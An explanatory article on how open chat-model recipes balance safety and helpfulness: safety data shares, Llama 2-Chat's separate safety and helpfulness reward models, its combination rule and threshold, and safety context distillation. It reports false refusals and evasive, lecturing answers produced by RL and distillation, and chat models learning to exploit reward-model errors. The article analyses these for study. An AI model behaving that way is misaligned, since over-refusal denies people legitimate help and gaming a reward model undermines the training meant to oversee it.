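# Safety data and separate safety reward models in open chat model recipes

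## What can an open recipe adjust to trade safety against helpfulness?

A base language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can continue a question with more questions, and it doesn't consistently decline any kind of request. To make a chat model, which answers questions and follows instructions, a team trains the base model further on a much smaller collection of examples and judgements. A recipe is the published sequence of data, training stages and settings. Many recipes include safety data, which are examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests or to properly answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

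A chat model can comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes both failures in Meta's Llama 2-Chat. An early version wrote a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars when a tester requested one, and later versions sometimes refused harmless prompts containing words like "bomb". Most safety-related choices in a recipe make one of these failures less likely and the other more likely.

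### From base model to chat model

The usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, raising the probability it gives to each piece of those answers. If the example answer to a harmful request is a refusal, the model learns to refuse such requests. Recipes vary widely in how much data they use. Touvron and colleagues stopped at 27,540 examples from hired annotators because they found that a small, clean set gave better results than millions of examples from other sources. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the Allen Institute for AI's recipe, used 939,344 prompts.

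SFT trains the model on good answers without comparing them to bad ones. Preference training adds this comparison through preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers. A human or another model marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. A team can use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers, or to train the chat model directly.

In a reinforcement learning (RL) stage, the chat model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For Llama 2-Chat, the scores came from reward models, and Meta repeated the cycle over several rounds with fresh preference data. Tülu 3 instead uses SFT, then direct training on preference pairs, then RL. In its RL stage, a program checks whether a maths answer is right or an instruction was followed exactly, and nothing rewards refusals.

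### How preference pairs become a score

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score. The standard training loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The squeezed difference is the model's estimate of the probability that the judge prefers $y_c$. If the two answers get equal scores, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. A lead of 2 points for the chosen answer brings the probability to 0.88 and the loss down to 0.13. If the rejected answer leads by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss over all pairs small.

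The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so a score of 1.3 means nothing by itself. This matters when a team has two reward models, because the loss does not align their zero points.

The loss formula is also the same whichever quality annotators judge. Touvron and colleagues give the example of detailed bomb-making instructions, which one annotator could mark as helpful and another, working from safety guidelines, would reject. If the labels are swapped, the same formula trains a reward model with the opposite preference.

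During RL the team usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, $r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. The KL term measures how far the model's distribution over answers has drifted from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Without a constraint like this, the model can learn to produce answers that score well only because the reward model overrates them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Its loss is

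$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the stage began. The log-ratio takes the place of $r$ above, so an answer scores well if $\pi$ gives it a higher probability than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. Tülu 3 uses a variant that corrects for answer length. Plain DPO has no separate safety and helpfulness scores to weigh against each other, so whoever labels each pair decides the trade-off when choosing the preferred answer.

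### Why the two aims were thought to conflict

The early evidence came from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), in which crowdworkers held two kinds of conversation with language models. In one, the workers asked for help and picked the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which the researchers treated as the rejected one.

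They trained reward models on mixtures running from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%, always with 42,000 comparisons in total. A reward model trained on only one kind of data scored far below the 50% expected by chance on the other, which means it had learned a preference that was systematically backwards for that task. Mixing the data largely fixed this, and the largest models, at 52 billion parameters, were much less sensitive to the exact mixture than the smallest, at 13 million.

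The conflict also appeared in the chat models. Some early versions gave the same response to every remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to harmlessness being easier to achieve than helpfulness. A model can get a good harmlessness score on almost any provocation just by recognising it and replying "I can't answer that". Being helpful takes more skill, so RL maximised harmlessness while helpfulness lagged. Using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts in RL partly fixed the problem.

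The paper leans somewhat towards attributing the tension between helpfulness and safety to the way Anthropic gathered its data, rather than to a general law. Because workers always steered towards the more harmful answer, the data showed the models what to avoid but very little of what a skilful reply to a harmful request looks like, such as explaining the objection and persuading the person to reconsider. The best answer available was a blunt refusal. *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's follow-up of December 2022, aimed to reduce the tension by eliminating evasive answers and encouraging the model to explain its objections.

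Safety and helpfulness surely still conflict to some extent on requests that are harmful under any reading, because helping fully would itself be harmful, but they need not conflict on harmless requests. A model that could perfectly distinguish the two kinds of request could refuse the harmful ones and still answer the harmless ones, and the better results of larger models are consistent with this.

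### What a team can change

Five choices in a recipe act on the balance most directly.

- The safety share in SFT: safety examples as a percentage of all examples in the stage. In Tülu 3 it is about 12% of prompts.
- The safety share in the preference data, which a team can set independently of the SFT share.
- Whether safety gets its own reward model, as in Llama 2-Chat, or shares one with everything else.
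- The combination rule, if there are two scores: the formula that turns them into one training signal.
- Whether the team filters refusals out of its general data.

A safety share is a crude measure because it counts examples without accounting for their length or content. Lambert and colleagues weight every token (a word or piece of a word) equally in SFT, so in their setup a two-sentence refusal affects the model less than a long worked maths solution does. Ten thousand refusals also make up the same share as ten thousand examples split evenly between refusals and full answers to borderline prompts (harmless requests that look harmful on the surface), but the two sets teach the model quite different lessons about when to refuse.

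A team with a single reward model can weight the losses instead of changing the share of safety data, with a similar effect. Bai and colleagues multiplied the harmlessness loss by a factor $\lambda$ between 1 and 10. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness pairs by 7.4% for the smallest reward model and 1.5% for the largest, so a setting that suits one model size may be wrong for another.

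A recipe can change how it combines the safety and helpfulness scores. Suppose, with invented scores, that a refusal to a borderline medical question gets 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a frank answer gets 0.6 and 0.8. If the two scores are added, the frank answer has the higher total, 1.4 to 1.0. If safety is weighted four times as heavily, the refusal does, 3.7 to 3.2. Changing the rule would reverse the direction in which RL pushes the chat model, even with the same data and reward models. Llama 2-Chat's rule instead picks one of the two scores for each answer.

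Whether to filter refusals out of the general data is an easy choice to overlook. The answers in this data are often written by an existing chat model, including its refusals. A recipe with no safety examples can therefore still teach some refusal, and removing every "I'm sorry, but I can't" may remove more safety training than the team intended. Tülu 3's SFT answers come partly from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so some of its refusal behaviour may also come from GPT-4o.

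### Two kinds of error

A model can make two kinds of error when it decides whether to answer a request. Unsafe compliance means giving real help with a harmful request, and false refusal means refusing a harmless one. Touvron and colleagues sensibly count a refusal as false only if it comes from a misplaced safety concern, so a model that declines a video call because it cannot make one has not falsely refused.

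Here are invented counts for two models on a test of 200 harmful and 50 harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 150 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| B | 200 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Each error rate is calculated only over the requests where that error is possible. Model A complies with 50 of the 200 unsafe requests, so its unsafe compliance rate is 25%. It refuses 5 of the 50 safe requests, so its false refusal rate is 10%. Model B refuses everything, so its unsafe compliance rate is 0% and its false refusal rate is 100%.

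Measured by the share of all 250 requests handled correctly, Model A scores 195/250, or 78%, and Model B scores 200/250, or 80%. Model B scores higher even though it is unusable, because the test contains four harmful requests for every harmless one, so harmful requests count four times as much in the average.

Giving the two halves equal weight helps, because Model A then scores 82.5% and Model B 50%. But a third model with no unsafe compliance and a false refusal rate of 35% would also score 82.5%. The average can't show whether a developer should prefer it to Model A, because that depends on what the harmful requests are and who is asking.

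Real benchmarks have the same weakness. Lambert and colleagues report one safety score, the mean of six tests. Four of them reward only refusal. The other two also contain harmless prompts: XSTest has 250 alongside 200 unsafe ones, and WildJailbreakTest has 210 alongside 2,000 harmful ones. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first four tests and 44% on XSTest. Its six-test mean would be about 89%, or about 82% if the two parts of WildJailbreakTest count equally. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a usable model, scores 75.2% on the same suite. The mean alone can't show that Tülu 3 didn't get its score by refusing everything, but the separate XSTest result does. Its final 8-billion-parameter model scores 93.3% on that test, which is impossible without answering most of the harmless prompts.

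The counts also depend on how the answers are classified. The earliest versions of Llama 2-Chat tended to give unsafe answers without comment, while Meta's testers found that slightly later versions would call the content inappropriate and then supply it anyway. A judge that looks only for an apology would count this as a refusal. Lambert and colleagues use WildGuard, a classifier that labels each answer as a refusal or compliance, and any labeling errors carry over into the measured rates.

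### Open weights and open data

An open model has open weights, which means anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training produced. Some open models also have open data, which means anyone can download their training examples.

Llama 2-Chat is open in the first sense only. Meta released the weights at three sizes, code examples and a guide to responsible use, and its paper describes the training method in detail. Meta did not release the 1,418,091 preference comparisons it collected for its reward models. Outsiders can measure how often Llama 2-Chat refuses and can train it further, but they cannot repeat Meta's training with half the safety data to see what changes, so the evidence on how the amount of safety data affects the model comes from Meta.

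Tülu 3 comes with its SFT and preference data, its training and evaluation code, and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from every stage. Anyone can delete the safety examples and rerun SFT, which took Lambert and colleagues six hours on 32 graphics processors for the 8-billion-parameter model. They can also run the same refusal test on the checkpoint from each stage without any training.

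## How did Llama 2-Chat train and combine two reward models?

Meta did not release Llama 2-Chat's preference data, but in July 2023 Touvron and colleagues described most of what the team did with it. They trained one reward model to score helpfulness and another to score safety. For each answer the chat model wrote during RL, a fixed rule chose which score to use. They separated the two because Bai and colleagues had found a tension between helpfulness and safety a year earlier. A single reward model would have to pick the better answer and also detect adversarial prompts, which try to get round the model's refusals.

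### Collecting the comparisons

An annotator wrote a prompt and chose between two answers to it. To make the answers differ, Meta drew them from two variants of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The annotator also rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure").

Meta treated helpfulness and safety as separate tasks, each with its own guidelines. For helpfulness, annotators judged how well an answer met the request. For safety, they tried to write prompts that would provoke unsafe behaviour, then picked the safer answer. The guidelines listed risky topics to try, from theft and terrorism to unqualified medical advice, and styles of attack such as false premises, misspellings and role play. Under the guidelines, a good answer would deal with any immediate danger, explain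 the risks, and then give further information if possible. Anthropic's workers had picked the more harmful answer at each turn, so Meta's comparisons carried more information about how to answer a bad request well.

During the safety task, Meta also collected a label showing which of the two answers, if either, were safe. In 18% of pairs only the preferred answer was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer answer.

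Fewer than 20% of the pairs contain one safe and one unsafe answer. In the 35% where both answers are unsafe, the standard loss trains the reward model to score one above the other without indicating that both are unsafe.

Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. It needed new ones as the chat model changed because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on. As the chat model improved, annotators found the two answers harder to separate, and the share of "negligibly better" ratings rose. Safety made up a small part of the data. Meta worked with about 0.1 million safety examples and 0.9 million helpfulness examples in its experiment on the amount of safety data.

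### Training the reward models

Meta started each reward model from a copy of a chat model checkpoint and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. Touvron and colleagues wanted the reward model to share the chat model's knowledge, since a mismatch between the two models' knowledge could lead the reward model to favour made-up facts. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, later found that RL worked much less well when the reward model came from a different starting model than the chat model or had trained on different kinds of prompts.

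Meta trained on batches of 512 pairs and went through the data only once, because longer training could overfit. It also added a margin to the standard loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big).$$

The margin $m$ depends on the annotator's rating. In the larger of two versions Meta tried, it is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Suppose the chosen answer already scores 2 points higher than the rejected one. With no margin, the loss is 0.13, so training changes the scores little. With a margin of 3, the loss is 1.31, and training keeps widening the gap.

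The larger margin helped only slightly, raising average accuracy on helpfulness pairs from 62.5% to 62.9%. Accuracy rose 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and fell 0.2 on the near-ties. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, which Touvron and colleagues flagged as a possible problem for RL algorithms that are sensitive to how rewards are distributed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as the data grew. Training on the strength of a preference has not become standard practice, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

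The data mixes matter more to how separate the reward models were, because each model trained on both helpfulness and safety data. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model used 90% safety data, from Meta's comparisons and Anthropic's public harmlessness set, and 10% helpfulness data.

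The 10% of helpfulness data in the safety reward model's training mix helped most on pairs in which both answers were safe. Annotators probably often chose between those answers on ordinary quality, which would explain the benefit. The helpfulness data may also have kept the safety model from preferring less helpful answers, a problem with the harmlessness-only reward models of Bai and colleagues.

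The safety reward model was also trained with an auxiliary safety loss. Touvron and colleagues give no formula for it and say only that it teaches the model to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. It is probably a classification loss on the safety label. They compared the safety model with and without this loss on the safety test set.

| Measure | Without auxiliary loss | With auxiliary loss |
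|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy, only the chosen answer safe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, both answers safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy, both answers unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Unsafe answers scored below 0.5 | 73.0% | 90.4% |

Training on the safety label hardly changes accuracy, but it raises the share of unsafe answers scored below 0.5 by 17 percentage points. Adding 3 to every raw score would not change the ranking loss, but it would move many unsafe answers above 0.5. The safety label gives the scores a fixed reference point, which Meta needed because its combination rule compares each safety score with a fixed threshold.

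### Do the accuracy gaps justify two models?

Accuracy here means the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing gets 50%. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing.

| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety, all | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, "significantly better" | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Safety, "negligibly better" | 55.3% | 54.5% |
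| Helpfulness, all | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness, "significantly better" | 64.6% | 80.7% |
| Helpfulness, "negligibly better" | 52.2% | 54.7% |

These low averages aren't unusual. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a commentary written days after the release, puts typical reward model accuracy at 65–75% and attributes this to the data, which pools the noisy preferences of many people. In 82% of the labelled safety pairs, the two answers are both safe or both unsafe, so the safety average mostly measures something other than how well the model spots unsafe answers.

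The safety model is clearly less accurate than the helpfulness model on helpfulness, trailing it by 7 points overall and by 16 on the clearest pairs. That is a reason not to use a safety model alone. The case for training a separate safety model depends on the helpfulness model being inaccurate on safety, where it trails the safety model by 1.7 points overall, with no error bars.

Part of that gap may come from the auxiliary loss rather than from separating the data. Without that loss, the safety model's accuracy was 63.7%, only 0.9 points higher than the helpfulness model's. Meta could have added the same loss to a single reward model.

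The clear-cut safety pairs make a better argument. Accuracy on them is 94.3% against 89.9%, or 5.7 errors per hundred pairs instead of 10.1, a reduction of more than two fifths. Errors on these pairs probably also do the most harm, and Touvron and colleagues emphasise that accuracy on distinct answers matters most for the chat model.

A better reward model may not produce a better chat model, although Touvron and colleagues expected reward model gains to carry over directly, other things being equal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points to several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models. In the RL runs of *RewardBench 2*, every reward model scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on that benchmark led to similarly good results. These findings concern general performance rather than refusals, but they make it hard to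 infer a safer chat model from a 1.7-point edge.

Meta did not report the most informative comparison, which would test the pair against a single reward model trained on all the data with the same auxiliary loss. The helpfulness model comes closest to that single model because its training mix included safety comparisons. It scored 62.8% on safety pairs, while OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 58.1% when asked to choose the better answer. Bai and colleagues suggested that a reward model trained on mixed data may in effect learn to classify the request first and then score the answer accordingly. Their larger models handled mixed data better, perhaps because they were better at classifying requests. If so, the argument for two reward models gets weaker as models grow.

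In later Llama work, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes one reward model "covering different capabilities", while *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) again uses two, a helpfulness model built on Llama 3 70B and a safety model built on Llama 3 8B.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports something close to the missing comparison, though only on small models. It covers 54 reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, or both. The models trained on both often did worse than those trained on one. On pairs where the correct choice was to refuse a dangerous request, the harmless-only models were right 95.8% of the time and the mixed models only 41.6%.

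Their results on the two halves of XSTest complicate the picture.

| Training data | Prefers refusal when it should | Prefers an answer when it should | Mean of the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The harmless-only models score highly on unsafe prompts because they rate refusals higher on almost every prompt. Only the mixed models usefully distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones. A pair of specialists like these could still beat a mixed model, but only if something else correctly decides which specialist should score each answer. Meta's specialists were less extreme because each was trained on both helpfulness and safety data, but they also depend on that decision being correct.

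### The combination rule

In Llama 2-Chat, the combination rule makes that decision. Let $R_s(x,y)$ be the safety score and $R_h(x,y)$ the helpfulness score for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, each squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The combined score is

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15,\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Meta tagged prompts in its dataset that might draw out unsafe answers, and used only the safety score for answers to those prompts. For untagged prompts, it used the helpfulness score unless the answer's safety score was below 0.15, in which case it used the safety score.

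Three more steps turn the chosen score into a reward:

$$R(x,y) = \text{whiten}\big(\text{logit}(R_c(x,y))\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The logit, $\log\frac{R_c}{1-R_c}$, reverses the sigmoid that squeezed the scores into the range 0 to 1. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 2.2 and 0.99 into 4.6, so differences near the ends of the scale count for more. Whitening normally means rescaling a batch of numbers to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is a known refinement in this kind of training, and Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* lists it among the details of policy training. Touvron and colleagues used whitening to stabilize training and balance the reward against the KL penalty. They set $\beta$ to 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and to 0.005 for the two larger ones.

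Here are three invented answers, in a batch whose logits have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Each answer has a KL of 20, and $\beta$ is 0.01, so the penalty is 0.2.

| Answer | Safety tag | Safety | Helpfulness | Score used | Logit | Whitened | Final reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal | Yes | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Frank answer | No | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
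| Slightly franker answer | No | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 | −1.82 | −1.54 | −1.74 |

The two frank answers have almost the same safety score, yet their rewards differ by 2.67. On untagged prompts, the safety score doesn't affect the reward once it is above the threshold, so an answer with a safety score of 0.16 gets the same reward as an equally helpful answer with 0.99. The frank answer at 0.16 also gets the same reward as the refusal, although the two rewards come from different reward models and measure different things.

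A weakness of this design is that the rule treats a safety score of 0.9 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 as equally good, although the two models share no common scale. Meta compared each model's scores with human ratings on a seven-point scale and found that higher scores went with higher ratings. This shows that each scale is sensible by itself, but not how much helpfulness a given amount of safety is worth.

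The threshold stops an unsafe answer from earning credit for being helpful, but the mismatch can still rank it above a harmless one. For example, one answer to an untagged prompt might be harmless but useless, with a helpfulness score of 0.10, while another is unsafe, with a safety score of 0.14. The unsafe answer would get the higher reward.

The tag matters even more than the threshold, as shown by two answers that Touvron and colleagues published to illustrate disagreement between the models. One explains how the people behind a Ponzi scheme set it up, and it scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. The other refuses to help someone cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, and it scores 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. If both prompts have a safety tag, the rule uses the safety scores. If neither has one, it uses the helpfulness scores, and training pushes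 towards explaining the scheme and away from the refusal.

The method therefore depends heavily on tagging prompts correctly, but Touvron and colleagues don't report what share of prompts were tagged or how often the tags were wrong. Tagging a borderline prompt removes any direct reward for answering it well, while failing to tag a harmful one leaves the 0.15 threshold as the only protection. Interconnects praised the two-model technique but said that these cases where the two models disagree needed work.

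### What the 0.15 threshold catches

Meta measured the 0.15 threshold on its safety test set and found a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. This recall means that 55 of every 100 unsafe answers scored below the threshold and the other 45 were missed. This precision means that 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, so about 7 safe answers scored below it for every 55 unsafe ones.

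The effect of missing 45 in 100 harmful answers depends on whether the prompt is tagged. If it is, the missed answers still get their safety score, which may be low enough to discourage them. On an untagged prompt, the rule uses only their helpfulness score, which can be very high for a detailed harmful answer.

A higher threshold would have caught more unsafe answers, since 90.4% of them scored below 0.5 with the auxiliary loss. But a threshold of 0.5 would also have caught at least as many safe answers as 0.15 did, and probably a lot more, and those answers would have lost their helpfulness scores. Touvron and colleagues don't give the precision at 0.5, so it is unknown how many more safe answers would have been caught.

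Another problem with the figure of 0.89 is that the prompts in the safety test set come from annotators who were trying to provoke unsafe answers, and often succeeded. If the test set has the same mix as the labelled safety data, about 44% of its answers are unsafe, counting half the answers in the 18% of pairs with one unsafe answer and all the answers in the 35% with two. There are then about 127 safe answers for every 100 unsafe ones, and flagging 7 of those safe answers is a false alarm rate of roughly 5%.

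Meta measured the threshold's precision and recall on provocative prompts, but the threshold only changes anything on untagged prompts, where unsafe answers should be much rarer. Suppose that 1 answer in 100 to untagged prompts is unsafe, and that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same. For every 55 unsafe answers it flagged, the threshold would also flag about 530 safe ones, and precision would fall from 89% to about 9%. The true precision is surely higher, because a recipe or a maths solution is easier to recognise as safe than a careful reply to a provocation. Recall could also be worse than 55% if unsafe answers to innocent-looking prompts are subtler.

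### How rejection sampling and PPO used the scores

Meta trained five RL versions of the chat model, using two methods. In rejection sampling, the model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the model trains on the best one as in SFT. Meta used only this method until the fourth version. After that, it ran rejection sampling first and then proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the model generates one answer per prompt and training adjusts the probability of that answer according to its reward. PPO updates the model between batches, so later answers come from the updated model.

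Only the 70-billion-parameter model wrote answers for rejection sampling, and the smaller models trained on its answers. Up to the third version, Meta used only answers from the previous version. Some skills, such as writing rhyming poems, then got worse, and Meta fixed this by including the best answers from all earlier versions.

Rejection sampling uses only the ranking of the answers to a prompt. Taking the logit and whitening don't change which answer ranks first, so if one answer scores 0.9, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 is rejected just as one with 0.01 is. PPO also uses the size of the reward, so the jump at a safety score of 0.15, the spread of the scores and the strength of the KL penalty all affect how much training changes the model.

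Touvron and colleagues describe the combination rule as part of PPO. For rejection sampling, they mention only the best reward model available at the time and don't explain how they combined the safety and helpfulness scores. If they applied the same rule, sampling more answers to an untagged prompt would have increased the chance of an unsafe answer scoring above 0.15 for safety and then being selected for its helpfulness score.

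PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 answers each, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 scored answers per run. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so a full run took 18 to 37 hours.

Meta tested the effect of safety training during RL by comparing two intermediate checkpoints, one trained with adversarial prompts in the RL stage and one without. Adding the adversarial prompts raised safety scores on the safety test set and left fewer answers with scores near zero. The distribution of helpfulness scores on the helpfulness test set stayed about the same. These results are encouraging, but Meta scored the answers with its own reward models, and the chat model may have learned to exploit their errors.

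Bai and colleagues had demonstrated this problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained chat models against one reward model and checked them with the other. The two reward models' scores were close early in training, but later the one used for training gave higher scores than the other did. Meta watched for the same effect with an additional reward model trained on public data and saw no divergence. Meta suggested that its regular updates to the models may have helped.

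Users still found refusals that had not shown up in the helpfulness scores. Interconnects reported that Llama 2-Chat declined to explain how to make spicy mayo or how to kill a process (stop a running computer program). It favored the explanation that too much RL against reward models that are right only 65–75% of the time had made the chat model overlearn whatever they scored highly. A more specific possibility is that Meta tagged prompts containing words like "kill" as safety-related. Under the combination rule, a cautious refusal would then have earned a high reward, and the helpfulness model's low score would not have counted.

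## What did safety context distillation add to Llama 2-Chat?

Safety context distillation gave Meta another source of safe answers for training, besides those written by annotators. The chat model wrote answers while following a safety instruction, and Meta removed the instruction before training on them. Meta needed these sources because rejection sampling uses a reward model to choose among answers the chat model has already written. If all the chat model's sampled answers to a hard adversarial prompt are unsafe, rejection sampling trains it on the least bad one.

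### Safe answers written by annotators

For the safety part of SFT, annotators wrote adversarial prompts and the safe, helpful answers the model should give. In one published example, the annotator responds to a request for a brutal roast full of swearing by declining and suggesting constructive feedback instead. Meta mixed these demonstrations into the general SFT data so that the model would follow the safety guidelines to some extent before RL began.

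Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting demonstrations after a few thousand, and Meta moved its effort to preference data. The model had quickly learned to explain why a topic was sensitive and to offer further information. Its safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so more demonstrations might have taught it to write worse ones. Touvron and colleagues also argue that a model trained by SFT copies poor examples along with good ones, while people can often recognise a better answer than they could write.

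If there were 3,000 safety demonstrations and they were part of the 27,540 SFT annotations, they made up about 11% of the total, close to Tülu 3's 12%. But Meta stopped collecting demonstrations because of the quality of the answers, and it didn't report training on larger or smaller sets to see how many the model needed.

### Where context distillation came from

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced context distillation at Anthropic as a way to do without a long prompt. The prompt consisted of 14 example conversations the researchers had written, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. A plain language model behaved like an assistant when this text came before the user's message, but the text took up space in the model's limited context and processing it took extra computation.

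Simply training on the 14 conversations would have a different effect. If a model reads the numbers 1 to 63, it predicts 64 next. If it trains on that list instead, it learns that such lists are common, but it doesn't begin a new text with 64. To reproduce the effect of reading the prompt, Askell and colleagues minimised

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X|C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large general corpus, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model being trained. The loss is zero when $p_\theta$ makes the same predictions without the prompt as $p_0$ makes with it.

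In models of 12 billion parameters and above, distillation reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did. Human raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation slightly reduced quality. The prompt also improved scores on a harmlessness test, even though none of the example conversations in it showed the assistant refusing a harmful request.

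### Meta's safety instructions

Meta used short safety instructions instead of example conversations, and adversarial prompts instead of general text. For each adversarial prompt $x$, the procedure was:

1. Put a safety instruction $C$ before $x$ and let the chat model write an answer $y_C$.
2. Remove $C$.
3. Train the model to give $y_C$ in response to $x$ alone.

The training loss for one answer is $-\log p_\theta(y_C|x)$. Averaged over many answers sampled with the instruction $C$, it equals the KL divergence between $p_0(\cdot|C,x)$ and $p_\theta(\cdot|x)$ plus a constant. Before filtering, Meta's method therefore has the same objective as Askell and colleagues' method, except that Meta estimates it from samples and uses only adversarial prompts.

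Meta generated the instructions automatically from templates, using adjectives such as "responsible", "respectful" and "wise" in the hope that the model would associate them with safe answers. One instruction told the model to point out what was wrong with a question instead of claiming not to know the answer. Another said that the question had been flagged as unsafe and asked for a safe and positive response.

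Annotators had also labelled prompts by risk category, so Meta could add an answer template for each category. In the template for crime and fraud, Meta told the model to deal with any immediate danger, refuse the request, suggest legal alternatives and invite the user to rephrase.

Touvron and colleagues illustrate the difference with a request for a "silly guide" meant to convince someone that the moon landing was faked. Under a generic instruction to avoid harmful content, the model refuses, says that the landing was not faked, and calls conspiracy theories disrespectful to the people involved. The misinformation template is an instruction to refute the false claim, provide evidence with sources and suggest further reading. With this template, the model again refuses, then recommends fact-checking and credible sources.

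Touvron and colleagues consider the tailored instruction more relevant, but this example supports that poorly. The answer written with the template never mentions the moon landing and offers no evidence, while the generic answer at least contradicts the claim. A user who asks for a silly guide may just want a joke, in which case both answers are false refusals.

Generic safety instructions raised the scores that the safety reward model gave Llama 2-Chat's answers, and instructions with category templates raised them further. The gains were large where the original answer had scored poorly, but the instruction could lower the score of an answer that was already good.

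Some of that pattern would appear even if the instruction did nothing. Very low and very high scores are partly luck, so a second random answer to the same prompt will tend to score higher after a very low score and lower after a very high one. But luck can't explain why scores rose overall, so the instruction probably did help.

These scores are for answers the model wrote with the instruction in its prompt, before it was trained on them. Meta presented distillation as a quick way to get better answers to hard adversarial prompts, which RL could then improve further. Touvron and colleagues don't compare finished chat models trained with and without distillation, so how much it contributed to Llama 2-Chat's final safety is unknown.

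### What went wrong without safeguards

Distillation on ordinary, helpful prompts made the model's answers worse and led to more false refusals. One user asked why other people think he or she likes fried chicken. Before distillation, the model listed possible reasons, including cultural associations, and warned against assumptions based on race. After distillation, it lectured the user about stereotypes instead of answering. Meta's first safeguard against these problems was to distil only on adversarial prompts.

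Even there, the model sometimes paid too much attention to the instruction and fell back on general warnings. A user asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are "fat and lazy". The original answer said no and traced the symbol to a cartoon by Thomas Nast. The distilled answer objected to political stereotyping and left out the history. Meta therefore added a selection step, which kept the new answer $y_C$ only if the safety reward model scored it above the original answer $y_0$:

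$$R_s(x,y_C) > R_s(x,y_0).$$

The selection step prevents distillation from replacing an answer with one that the reward model scores as less safe. But it has no minimum score, so an answer that scores 0.10 can replace one that scores 0.05, even though both are below the 0.15 threshold Meta used in RL.

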